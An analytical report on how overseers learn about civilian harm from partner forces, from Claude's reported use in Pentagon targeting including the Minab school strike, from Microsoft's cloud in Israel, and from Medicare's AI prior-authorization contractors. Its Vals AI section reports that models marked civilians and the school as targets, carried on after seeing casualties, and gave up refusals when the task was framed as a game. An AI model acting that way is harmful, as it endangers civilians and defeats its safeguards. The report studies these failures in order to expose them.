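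GAO made four recommendations, and by April 2026 the government had carried out one. In August 2023 the State Department issued guidance on how to respond when a foreign government harms civilians with American equipment. GAO counts that recommendation as implemented, but that status doesn't show how often anyone has used the guidance. The Pentagon still had not finished guidance for its own staff on reporting misuse. It also had not fully assessed whether its advice reduced harm, and officials said in March 2026 that they had had to shift priorities. The fourth recommendation asked the State Department to give Congress current information on whether the two governments were trying to protect civilians. The department had certified this once, in 2018, then skipped two further certifications, saying that American refuelling had stopped. Its later briefings to Congress did not cover the required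 points.

### What the Pentagon counted for 2025

Every year the Pentagon has to tell Congress how many civilians US military operations killed, but it counts only casualties from weapons that US forces operated. A bomb dropped from an American aircraft counts even if a multinational staff planned the strike and a foreign soldier guided it in, while the same bomb dropped from a Saudi aircraft does not. The Pentagon therefore gives no figure for harm done by partner forces in Iraq, Syria and Somalia, where American forces spent 2025 supporting them.

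Within those limits, the Pentagon reported 153 civilians killed and 243 injured in 2025. Singh and Ali (2026), writing for Reuters, reported two killed and two injured in 2024. All of the 2025 casualties came from three air strikes in April, during an American campaign against the Houthis. The Pentagon report's table and text don't match for the third strike.

| Strike in Yemen | Killed | Injured |
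|---|---|---|
| 6 April, Sanaa | 5 | 25 |
| 17 April, Ras Isa port | 80 | 171 |
| 28 April, Saada, according to the table | 68 | 47 |
| 28 April, Saada, according to the text | 47 | 68 |

The published totals match the table. Using the figures in the text would give totals of 132 killed and 264 injured, so the error is probably in the text. Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) also gives 68 deaths.

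The units involved did not visit the sites or interview witnesses for any of the three, because the area was contested. They worked from American intelligence, imagery and public sources, which the Pentagon describes as reliable and plentiful information. That may be enough to establish that a strike killed civilians, since the standard is only "more likely than not", but it is a weak basis for counting the dead in a burning port.

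On 1 February 2026 Central Command was still assessing 15 further incidents in Yemen, all reported by non-governmental organisations. Outside counts are already higher than the official one. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the Costs of War Project at Brown University found that US strikes in Yemen killed 208 civilians and wounded 341 during Donald Trump's second term. Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian casualties, counted reports of at least 224 killed in the spring 2025 campaign. If these counts are right, the Pentagon has acknowledged between 68 and 74 per cent of the deaths.

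That is a much higher share than in the war against Islamic State. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US-Led Coalition Admits Killing at Least 800 Civilians by Airstrikes* reported that by late 2017 the coalition had admitted to at least 800 civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria, that Airwars had counted more than 5,000, and that 695 reports were still open. The improvement may be largely due to the kind of strike. Two attacks that each killed dozens of people and drew worldwide attention account for nearly all of the 2025 total, and such attacks are harder to overlook than many attacks that each kill one or two.

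Some results arrive very late. The 2025 report adds eight civilians killed and 14 injured in a ground operation with air support at Al Baghdadi, Iraq, in January 2018, and a teenage boy killed by an air strike near El Burr, Somalia, in April 2018. Africa Command had already acknowledged that the same strike killed a woman and a child. It reopened the case after civil society organisations sent it information, looked again at the video with new methods and interviewed more people. A correction after eight years can still matter to a family, and perhaps to the way analysts read such video, but it comes too late for most of the officers who planned the strike, who will have moved to other posts.

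The US strike in Saada hit a detention centre for migrants. *From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) points out that the Saudi-led coalition had bombed the same complex a few years earlier with an American weapon. The United States had spent years training that coalition to avoid civilian harm before its own strike on the complex. The Pentagon's report does not explain why Central Command chose the target, so it is unknown whether the planners had a record of the earlier strike, whether they looked for one, or whether they discounted it.

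### What surveys on the ground found

For *The Uncounted* (2017), a New York Times Magazine investigation, Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal did for air strikes roughly what the phone survey would do for the water department. They went to areas of northern Iraq that Islamic State had recently lost, tried to identify every air strike in three of them, and found 103. They walked through the wreckage, photographed bomb fragments, compared satellite images, and interviewed survivors, local officials and informants. Then they gave the strikes' coordinates and dates to the coalition's analysts at an air base in Qatar and examined the answers.

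One in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians. The coalition's own figures implied about one in 157, so the rate they found was 31 times the official one. The method works because it starts from a list of strikes rather than complaints, so it includes strikes that nobody had reported. Its weakness is that it covers only three areas, which cannot represent the whole campaign. Still, if one treats the 103 strikes as a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 13 to 28 per cent, and even the lower figure is 20 times the official rate.

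The coalition carried out these strikes with its own aircraft and had logs and usually video of them. The United States starts with less evidence about strikes by a partner's aircraft, and I see no reason why it would miss fewer deaths.

RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, gave part of the explanation in *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (2022). Military intelligence concentrates on the enemy, it found, which leaves few resources for understanding the civilians nearby. *Understanding Civilian Harm in Raqqa*, another RAND study from that year, examined the 2017 battle for Islamic State's Syrian capital, in which the Syrian Democratic Forces fought in the streets and the United States supplied much of the firepower. It linked some of the harm to the decision to deploy few American ground troops, which made the attackers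 rely more on air strikes and artillery. That decision also left fewer Americans close enough to notice civilians before or after a strike.

### Rating partners in advance

An overseer that cannot see what an intermediary does can still assess beforehand how careful the intermediary is likely to be. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted an action plan on civilian harm that required such a check, called a baseline assessment, for every ally and partner. The assessment covers a partner's ability and willingness to prevent, investigate and respond to civilian harm, along with its norms, practices and past record. The Stimson Center's *Tracking Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan (CHMR-AP)* describes pilots of the assessment with two combatant commands, which each run military operations in a region or field.

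The Pentagon's policy office was supposed to supply a framework, and the first assessments, covering priority countries, were due in fiscal year 2023. According to the DoD Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, the office did not finish the framework until October 2024, and the commands could not have assessed all their partners by the September 2025 deadline. The inspector general now rates the whole objective "at risk".

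A finished baseline would help the United States decide what training to offer a partner, or whether to sell it bombs. But the baseline is a proxy measure based partly on the partner's record. A short record may mean that there were few incidents or that few were reported, and the assessor would need something like Khan and Gopal's list of strikes to tell which.

Knowing about harm also does not oblige anyone to act on it. Thompson and colleagues cite two civil society organisations that in late 2024 contrasted the plan's promises about partner forces with what they called virtually unconditional military support for Israel. Accounts of civilian deaths in Gaza were reaching Washington every day. More reporting would have changed little, because the rules for supplying weapons did not depend on it.

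### Who is left to receive the reports

The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the Pentagon's main office for this work, collects lessons and supports the commands. It had about 40 staff in January 2025 and nine by the end of that September, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026). In July 2026, officials told The Intercept that the number had not changed (*Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, 2026). Central Command's own team had shrunk from ten people to one. In May, its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, knew of one active civilian-casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions used in the war with Iran. Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents in that war.

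The Army also stopped paying for a database that was to hold civilian-harm reports from all the commands in one format. The database was not yet in service, although critics describe the decision as scrapping a record. The DoD Inspector General notes that it was on track for first use in October 2025 and that testers had found it unusable. Its loss still matters because, without a common record, nobody can easily check whether two commands are making the same mistake.

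Outsiders have trouble submitting reports. After the US attack on Venezuela in January 2026, Airwars tried to send evidence of civilian casualties to Southern Command and learned that the command had no way of receiving it. The Pentagon redirected the group to the nine people at the Center. But Africa Command has a public reporting page, and two of the six reports it dealt with in 2025 came through it.

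Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, replied to the inspector general that the department still complies with the law because it has a responsible senior official and the Center has full-time staff. The inspector general disagreed and listed both of its recommendations as unresolved in May 2026. There are signs that the department is reconsidering. Central Command's leaders wrote that the work had "enhanced our precision and accuracy, making us more lethal", according to ProPublica reporting carried by Defense One (2026). The Advocate reports that in April Colby sent the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, a new memo whose only proposal was to restart the programme.

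Some partners are building the kind of civilian-harm measures that Washington has cut. Thompson and colleagues mention a civilian-harm plan that the Nigerian Air Force announced in 2025 and a national policy that Somalia adopted in April 2026. Before future coalition operations, the Dutch defence ministry intends to agree with allies on a list of civilian-harm questions to discuss. If these efforts work, partners will have more to report, and the main obstacle to learning about harm will be on the American side.

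### What an AI system would learn from these records

An AI system that recommends targets or assesses damage has to learn from some record of past strikes, most obviously the official one. Going by Khan and Gopal's survey, a system trained on the coalition's figures for Iraq could reproduce its data perfectly and still underestimate the danger to civilians by a factor of 31. A damage-assessment system also usually judges from images whether a strike destroyed its target, so it would record the destruction of a farmhouse as a success even if the strike killed civilians.

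There is even less information about partners' strikes. The Pentagon does not count them, and sales staff do not track them. The only remaining sources are the partner's own account and the files of groups such as Airwars. Those files would improve the training data a lot, but their coverage is uneven, because a strike near a town with journalists and working phones is more likely to be recorded than one on an isolated farm.

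The AI tools the Center has built avoid this problem for now because they do not learn from strike results. One adds a layer of information about civilians to the maps in Maven, the military's AI-enabled targeting and planning platform. The other is a prototype assistant that answers staff officers' questions from the Center's store of knowledge about civilian harm. The Department of War says that in an Army exercise the assistant cut the time staff needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97 per cent, but it gives no figure for accuracy. The claim covers only checks of background information, though readers might take The Intercept's description, faster "civilian assessments", to mean faster investigations of deaths.

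CNA, a research organisation that works mainly for the US military, has made the most specific proposals. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski suggest that AI could warn a crew before a strike that civilians have just entered the area, that the scene has changed since someone estimated the likely damage, that the crew may have lost the real target and followed a different vehicle, or that a building carries a protected symbol such as a red cross. All four warnings depend on what is visible on camera at the time, so developers could test them on recorded video without knowing how past strikes turned out. That makes them unusually well suited to partnered operations. They would not help people who are out of the camera's sight, such as a family indoors, and only results from the ground would show how often people are missed this way.

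CNA's *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (2024) argues for a wider, data-driven approach and lists the characteristics of allies and partners among the factors planners must consider. A study the Center commissioned from another institute recommends using AI to analyse data on harm and working with allies and aid groups to collect more of it. Collecting more data is the harder of the two tasks for the Center's nine staff.

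Outsiders have almost no way to know whether a partner has already caused harm by acting on AI-derived intelligence from American forces. The public record for 2025 and 2026 is thin, and the Pentagon's two reports contain no case in which a partner acted on such intelligence. The closest example is an exercise in which a specialist from the Center adapted the civilian layer in Maven so that NATO allies could use it too. A real case could easily stay hidden. If Central Command sent a partner a list of AI-generated targets and the partner bombed the wrong house, the deaths would not enter the annual count, because no American had operated the weapon.

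## What can an AI developer know about its model's use in military strikes?

In the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, American forces fired their own weapons, so the US military should have the target files and strike images that it lacks when a partner carries out the strikes. Anthropic, which built Claude, one of the AI models involved, has neither. US Central Command uses Claude through the Maven Smart System, made by the data-analysis company Palantir. Central Command is responsible for the strikes, but only Anthropic can retrain Claude, so someone has to tell Anthropic if the model has a fault.

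### From Anthropic to Central Command

Anthropic and Palantir began offering Claude to the Pentagon together in 2024. Anthropic started working directly with the Pentagon a year later, but Palantir remained the main channel, according to *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’* (Mathews, 2026). "It's our stack that runs the LLMs," Karp told Mathews, meaning large language models such as Claude. In its lawsuit against the government, Anthropic described Claude as reportedly the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems.

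Anthropic knows what it supplied and how the model behaves in its own tests, but very little after that. Axios, in *Anthropic* (2026), reported that the company told a federal appeals court it cannot see how Claude is used once the Pentagon deploys it, and has no technical means of controlling it and no "kill switch". The government had argued that Anthropic might keep backdoor access but has since dropped that argument, so the two sides now agree on this point.

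Palantir runs the software around Claude, so it is better placed than Anthropic to know which functions call the model and how often. It is not publicly known whether Palantir's staff can read the classified questions and answers. Central Command can see the most, including the intelligence that goes in, the list of targets that comes out and the footage of the strike. But its officers can trace a bad entry on the list back to Claude only if Maven records which tool produced it, and there is no public account of what Maven records.

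### What Claude does in Maven

Published accounts agree that Claude helps with targeting but differ on how much. Manson and Chang (2026) wrote in the Bloomberg article *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike* that Claude and other tools in Maven help generate "points of interest" and help staff make decisions. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) says the tools generate targets, rank them by strategic importance and help match weapons to them. A Wall Street Journal report, which Olson (2026) quotes in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, lists intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles as uses. These differences matter because a point of interest is something for an analyst to examine, while a ranked target with a weapon assigned to it needs little more to become a strike order.

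None of these accounts separates Claude's work from the work of the other tools. Project Maven began in 2017, and Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* describes how the early system searched surveillance video for activity that resembled past car bombings. Image-recognition software could therefore produce an "AI-generated target" without Claude having processed anything about it.

A language model can read faster than an analyst. In one of Anthropic's targeting evaluations, the typical file was about 37,000 words long, which would take a person two and a half hours to read. Claude Mythos Preview produced a full assessment in about 11 minutes. Anthropic calls these results suggestive and does not offer them as a measure of performance in realistic settings.

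Central Command says it struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 by 6 April. Craig Jones, who lectures on war and conflict at Newcastle University, told Fortune (2026) that AI has vastly shortened the time between identifying a target and destroying it. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of military AI, warned in the Bloomberg article that human approval could become little more than a "rubber stamp".

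The strike rate is a reason for concern, but it doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target. Fifty teams working in parallel would have had 72 minutes per target, and planners may have approved many of the first day's targets weeks earlier. Better evidence would be the time each reviewer took and the share of suggestions they rejected, which Central Command could in principle collect but Anthropic could not.

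### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school, which is next to a military complex in Minab, southern Iran. According to The Next Web, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and several news organisations concluded that the missile was probably an American-made Tomahawk. As of June, the Pentagon had not publicly accepted responsibility, although Pete Hegseth had promised a "thorough probe" in March.

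The published death tolls differ, partly because they cover different groups of people. Amnesty reported at least 120 children killed and more than 150 people in total. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* gives a total of over 170, and Vision of Humanity gives 175. Amnesty's numbers are minimums, so the higher totals are consistent with them.

The cause is less clear. According to the Arms Control Association, a preliminary assessment by Central Command found that US intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long since become a school. The association says the building had been put on an AI-generated target list but calls AI's role in the strike unclear. In March, the radio programme Science Friday cited New York Times reporting that US officials thought AI was unlikely to be to blame. Later press accounts, which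 Newsweek covered in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), cited officials who blamed ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI as well as old intelligence. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir maintains there is no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If a military database still listed the school as part of the base, software that copied the entry onto a target list would have worked as designed. An officer who checked the list against the same database would have found a match. Palantir could then truthfully say that its software had not failed, even though the software had passed on the error and made it look like a new finding. The water department's valve map caused the same problem.

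Claude's role, if it had one, is not publicly known, and what Anthropic should do depends on it. If Claude never processed anything about the building, the model needs no repair. If it accurately summarised an old record, Anthropic might train it to flag the age of its sources. If Claude overlooked a newer document in the files that mentioned a school, the model has a reading fault. If it made up a military use for the building, the fault is much worse. The wreckage and the death toll are the same in all four cases, so Anthropic could distinguish them only with a record of Claude's inputs and outputs.

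Asking Claude does not reveal whether it was used in the strike. The New Republic's *Claude Is Guilt-Ridden About the War* discusses an apology in which the chatbot wrongly placed the school in Tehran, a 16-hour drive from its actual location, and counted all the dead as children. The public version of Claude has no access to what a military copy did on a classified network, so its apology is not evidence that Claude was involved.

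### "A human makes the final decision"

In June 2026 Emily Chang asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether Claude had played a role in the strike. Amodei replied that the company has no access to such information and does not know exactly how the military used its models. He called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen". He also said the use did not violate Anthropic's policies, because the company's principle is that "a human makes the final decision", and he thought it "was obeyed here".

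Even without seeing any of Claude's output, Amodei could know that a person very likely gave the order. People program a Tomahawk's target and order its launch, and Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, calls for human judgement over the use of force. The Next Web therefore went slightly too far in objecting that if Amodei doesn't know how the military used the model, he cannot know whether anyone obeyed the principle. Amodei had also qualified his statement with "I think".

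But a person giving the order is only the minimum the principle could require. According to The New Republic's *Who's Deciding Where the Bombs Drop in Iran?*, Amodei had argued in February that frontier AI systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. If that is the reason for involving a human, the human is there to catch the model's mistakes. Whether anyone at Central Command had a fair chance of doing so depends on what they saw, how long they had, and whether any of it came from a source other than the faulty database. Approval logs would establish part of this, and interviews with the officers might establish the rest. An assurance from the Pentagon would be weaker evidence, and Manson and Chang do not report that Amodei had received one.

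Amodei's claim of compliance is also weak evidence of how well Claude performs. A strike on a missile launcher and a strike on a school both comply with the rule if an officer approves them. The compliance rate would therefore be 100 per cent whether Claude's suggestions were good or bad, so it is a poor proxy measure for anyone trying to improve the model.

The rules themselves are in some doubt, too. Most accounts mention two red lines, fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, but Gioino (2026), in *Trump team livid about Dario Amodei’s principled stand*, wrote that Anthropic also banned "lethal" or "kinetic" uses. If such a ban applied in Iran, whether the military complied would depend on the details that Amodei says Anthropic lacks.

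Explaining why he accepts this position, Amodei argued that military decision-makers make terrible mistakes even in the best circumstances, and that a company basically has to leave policy to them. He thinks a stronger United States deters wars, and he worries that China and Russia could use AI to analyse intelligence and attack Taiwan and Ukraine while democracies fall behind. He also wants limits on the technology to prevent uses that undermine democratic values.

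Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who once directed Project Maven, supports military AI but is uneasy about it. He told a workshop at Stanford that putting Claude into Maven could dilute human judgement. "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?" he asked. He also said that officers might use the time they save to make more decisions instead of better ones.

Leaving policy to the military can work if the military learns from its mistakes. Central Command can correct its maps without Anthropic's help, and that may be the most important fix in this case. But it cannot retrain Claude, and its civilian harm team has shrunk to one person. If the strike did expose a fault in the model, someone at Central Command would have to recognise it as a model fault and be willing to tell Anthropic.

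### Asking about the Maduro raid

A developer could ask how the military used its model. In early 2026 the United States captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, in a raid that reportedly involved Claude. Citing The Hill, Gioino wrote that a senior Anthropic official had contacted a Palantir executive to question how the military had used the model, and that the executive took this as disapproval and passed the details to the Pentagon. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, later made a similar allegation.

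Anthropic denied to Fortune that it had discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon. It also denied raising the matter with industry partners, except in "routine discussions on strictly technical matters". There is no public record of any such conversation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the denial is accurate.

Both accounts give reason to doubt that a developer will learn how the military uses its model. If the Pentagon's is correct, Anthropic asked about one operation and the question was reported up the chain as a sign of disloyalty. If Anthropic's is correct, the company did not ask how the military had used its model in one of the most widely reported raids of the year. Other suppliers will have noticed that even being said to have asked can cause trouble. When the Pentagon announced a review of its relationship with Anthropic, with a $200 million contract at stake,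 its spokesman Sean Parnell said that partners must be willing to help "our warfighters win in any fight".

The review ended with Hegseth designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that threatened its business with other military contractors. Mathews notes that the two sides disagree about what started the feud, and much of it concerned whether Anthropic could write limits on Claude's use into its contract, so a question about Maduro is too simple an explanation for the designation. A federal judge in California sided with Anthropic. In Washington, an appeals court ruled on the designation by two votes to one. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that the company wanted all the court's judges to reconsider the ruling.

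The Pentagon has a reasonable case for keeping suppliers out of its operations. Details of a raid are secret for good reason, and a company that can inspect operations may be tempted to interfere with them. Karp argues for giving the military "wide license" because China, Russia and Iran will build such tools and use them against Americans anyway. In the same court filing, though, Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon can test Anthropic's models before deploying them.

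Testing before deployment would not have told either of them about Minab. Just Security proposes that Congress require the Pentagon to disclose whether, when and which targeting algorithms are implicated in civilian harm, even when they only supported a human decision. Under such a rule, a developer would not have to risk looking disloyal by asking. The rule would still need a definition of "implicated". Including every strike planned in Maven would make the list too long to be useful, but including only proven software faults would omit cases where the software correctly copied an outdated map entry.

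### Testing Claude on pictures of Minab

Outsiders without the military's records can still try to reconstruct the task. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, gave three such tasks to current models and published the results in November (*Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons*, 2026). It tested 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

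In the first task, models marked targets in drone images of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine. Vals built the scene in 3D with soldiers, civilians, journalists, medics and ambulances, and placed almost 200 camera views in it. The models often marked civilians, ambulances, and surrendering or incapacitated soldiers as targets.

In the second task, a model reported whether it could see people in a drone image, a strike followed each positive report, and the model then saw an image of the aftermath. Most models carried on after seeing casualties. In one run, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, went through all 30 locations and saw aftermath images after 20 of its reports. The models that did stop usually continued once Vals presented the task as a game. The feedback had little effect because nothing in the set-up made bad results a reason to act differently.

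For the third task, Vals gave the models real satellite images of the Minab site, taken in 2024 and 2025 before the strike, and asked them to mark and prioritise targets. The company ran 32 trials in each condition, so the published percentages represent small numbers of trials.

| Model | Marked the school, ordinary request | Marked the school, presented as a game |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% (22 of 32) | 72% (23 of 32) |
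| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 28% (9 of 32) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 41% (13 of 32) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 34% (11 of 32) |

The game changed Claude's result by one trial. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its 69 per cent runs from about 51 to 82 per cent, so the result is very unlikely to be a fluke, even with so few trials. The second column suggests that the OpenAI models look much safer in the first because they had mostly declined the task. When they accepted it, they too marked the school, in roughly a third of trials.

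Anthropic told TechCrunch that the examples violated its rules and that it was developing more safeguards. OpenAI said it was working on updates to its models' behaviour around drones and drone software. Vals reported that no provider's automatic filter had blocked any of its requests.

The test is weak evidence about the real strike. Opus 5.5 is newer than any model Central Command could have been running in February, and Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic has also built custom models for national security customers. The test used pictures, whereas the reported error in Minab was in the intelligence maps. If those maps listed the building as military, it could have been put on a target list whether or not Claude would have marked it. Vals says it did not measure accuracy in a deployed weapons system or performance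 in real American military workflows.

Vals also chose the site knowing what had happened there. The school is a former military building beside a military complex, which makes it hard to identify from above, and a trained analyst with only the same picture might also get it wrong. To judge whether 69 per cent is a bad score, one would want to know how often analysts mark this school and how often Claude marks schools elsewhere.

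The test is more useful for evaluating the next version of the model. It shows that a current Claude model repeatedly makes this mistake under conditions anyone can recreate. Anthropic can run the same images through a revised model and count the mistakes again without the Pentagon's help. But Anthropic cannot learn from the test how often the mistake happens in Maven, or whether officers catch it.

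### What Microsoft could see of the Israeli military

Microsoft was in a better position than Anthropic when it reviewed the Israeli military's use of its technology in 2025, because much of that use took place on Microsoft's own servers. In May, the *Microsoft statement on the issues relating to technology services in Israel and Gaza* reported that the company and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and reviewed documents. They found no evidence that anyone had used Microsoft's cloud or AI services to target or harm people in Gaza.

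Microsoft said in the same statement that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers and devices, or what happens in the Israeli defence ministry's government cloud, which other companies supply. The search that found "no evidence" therefore left out several of the places where evidence was most likely to be.

In August the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military eavesdropping agency, had stored recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud in Europe. Intelligence sources told the reporters that the recordings had helped the military prepare air strikes. The gaps Microsoft had listed in May do not explain why it missed this, because the recordings were stored in its own data centres.

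Microsoft opened a second review, and its president, Brad Smith, gave the first results on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. Reviewers searched Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages, but did not look at the ministry's content because the company promises customers privacy. The records supported parts of the Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper had sources with information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

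At least some of those records presumably existed in May. Microsoft learned from the reporting which unit and data centre to look at, and after that even accounts and emails were informative. It then disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for one unit of the ministry, saying that it does not supply technology for mass surveillance of civilians. It continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. The September update did not settle whether the recordings had guided any strike.

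This was possible because Microsoft had its own records to check the story against and the ability to switch the services off. Anthropic says it lacks both on the Pentagon's networks. But withdrawing a service also ends whatever view the supplier had of how it was used. According to the Guardian, the unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, so Microsoft's records will not show what the unit does with them next.

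## Can payment rules and audits keep Medicare's AI contractors accurate?

Microsoft learned from a newspaper where to look in its own records. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs Medicare, has far more control over the AI companies it hires. It writes their contracts, sets their pay and can audit their files. It also pays many of the later medical bills of patients whose care they turn down, so it has some evidence about results.

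### Asking before treating

Medicare insures Americans who are 65 or older or have disabilities. In traditional Medicare, doctors have mostly treated patients first and billed afterwards. Under *prior authorization*, the doctor asks for approval before the treatment, and the insurer may refuse to pay without that approval. Private insurers use prior authorization widely.

In January 2026 CMS began a six-year pilot in six states called WISeR, short for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction. It covers 13 services that the Trump administration considers prone to fraud or misuse, such as steroid injections into the spine for back pain (Tahir, *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, 2026). Each state has one contractor: Cohere Health in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona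 (Georgetown University's Medicare Policy Initiative, *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, 2026).

A doctor sends a request to the contractor, which uses AI to help check it against Medicare's existing coverage rules. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says the aim is to approve requests automatically wherever possible, but a clinician must review every denial. After a denial, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician. A doctor can also treat the patient without sending a request, but then the contractor reviews the bill before Medicare pays.

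The regional companies that process Medicare's claims still issue the formal denials, but they have to follow the AI contractor's decision. In *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), GAO therefore concluded that CMS had effectively given the AI contractors the authority to decide these claims. The health department, which includes CMS, had argued that the pilot leaves Medicare's coverage rules unchanged. GAO answered that a new decision-maker, using new technology and paid in a new way, could still decide claims differently under the same rules, though it called the ultimate effects unclear.

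### What a denial earns

The regional claims processors are paid for what their reviews cost. WISeR contractors get a share of the money that Medicare does not spend.

CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) explains how contractors are paid. For each qualifying denial, CMS takes the average amount it recently paid for that treatment in the region and reduces it by the percentage of such claims it used to deny. The contractor receives a share of the result, adjusted for quality. Suppose an injection visit usually costs Medicare $1,000 and Medicare used to deny 3 per cent of such claims. CMS would count $970 as saved, and a contractor with a 10 per cent share (an invented figure) would earn $97 for denying the request and nothing for approving it.

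CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes several conditions on contractors' pay. The contractor gets one payment per patient and service, however many times it denies the request, and it bears the cost of every new review. CMS expects this to encourage an accurate decision the first time. The contractor loses the payment if it later approves the request or an appeal overturns the denial. CMS also audits decisions, and it can cut the pay of contractors that are inaccurate or slow, demand a correction plan, withhold payments or end the agreement.

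Most of these conditions take effect only if somebody contests the denial. A doctor can formally appeal only a denied claim, and there is no claim until the patient has had the treatment. A doctor who wants to appeal over a $1,000 injection must therefore give the injection first and risk going unpaid. The doctor can resubmit instead, but then the same contractor decides again. If the doctor gives up, the contractor keeps its payment, which is one reason successful appeals are a poor measure of how many denials were wrong.

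A contested denial can still harm a patient at very little cost to the contractor. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, a report from the office of Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democratic opponent of the programme, describes Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old former mailman with severe back pain. The contractor, Virtix, denied his injection on 4 March and approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first application. In the meantime he could not drive or leave the house. Under the payment rule, Virtix would earn nothing from that denial, but his weeks at home would affect its pay only if they lowered its quality score.

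### Which results affect the pay

The *informativeness principle* is the 1979 result about paying for every outcome that carries information about conduct. In Bengt Holmström's version, a new measure is useful unless the existing ones are a *sufficient statistic* for effort, meaning that once the principal knows the existing measures, the probability of each value of the new one does not depend on how hard the agent tried.

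Contractors are paid for denials, but the number of denials provides little information about how carefully they review requests, because a careful reviewer and a careless one can each deny 1,000 a month. An audit provides much more information, and so does a claims appeal, because people outside the company decide it. A reversal after resubmission is weaker evidence because the contractor is reviewing its own decision.

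Tracking what happens to patients later would add information to all of these. If patients denied by one contractor later had surgery far more often than similar patients denied by another, the first contractor probably turned down people who needed treatment. In 2025, CMS planned to monitor such outcomes, including new painkiller prescriptions, emergency visits, unplanned hospital stays and deaths. But under its published payment method, CMS adjusts pay for accuracy and timeliness, and says only that it may add other measures later.

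CMS has a fair reason for caution. It wrote that separate quality measures for every service were infeasible, and a patient's later health depends on much besides one denied injection. Under Holmström's principle, a noisy measure should get a small weight, but not zero if it adds any information and costs nothing to collect.

Tying pay closely to what is easy to count also draws effort away from other work, as with the teachers paid by test scores. Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed this in 1991 and concluded that a flat fee may be best if the unmeasured work matters enough. A WISeR contractor has to find wasteful requests, approve good ones quickly, write clear letters, answer the telephone and teach doctors which documents to send. Teaching doctors well reduces its income, because complete requests lead to fewer denials. CMS counts poor outreach as poor performance, so it has seen at least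 part of this problem.

Medicare's history offers some support for the flat fee. CMS reports that prior authorization helped reduce spending on a group of outpatient procedures, including eyelid surgery and botulinum toxin injections, from $51 million to $35 million per half-year between late 2019 and late 2023. The regional claims processors that handled the requests did not earn more by denying them. But the argument for trying something else is that a reviewer paid only for its costs has little reason to look hard for waste or invest in better software.

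### How many audits would be enough

Suppose a contractor earns $100 from each wrong denial, doctors get 10 per cent of wrong denials reversed, and CMS charges a $500 penalty for each wrong denial that an audit finds. The contractor can expect to keep $90 per wrong denial. If CMS audits a share *a* of all denials, the expected penalty is $500*a*, which cancels the gain only if CMS audits at least 18 per cent. In general, the minimum share is (1 − r) × g / F, where g is what the contractor earns from a wrong denial, r is the share reversed and F is the penalty.

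| Change to the example | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| Doctors get half of the wrong denials reversed | 10% |
| Auditors recognise only 60% of the wrong denials they examine | 30% |
| The penalty is 100 | 90% |
| The penalty is 80 | Impossible, since it would be 112.5% |

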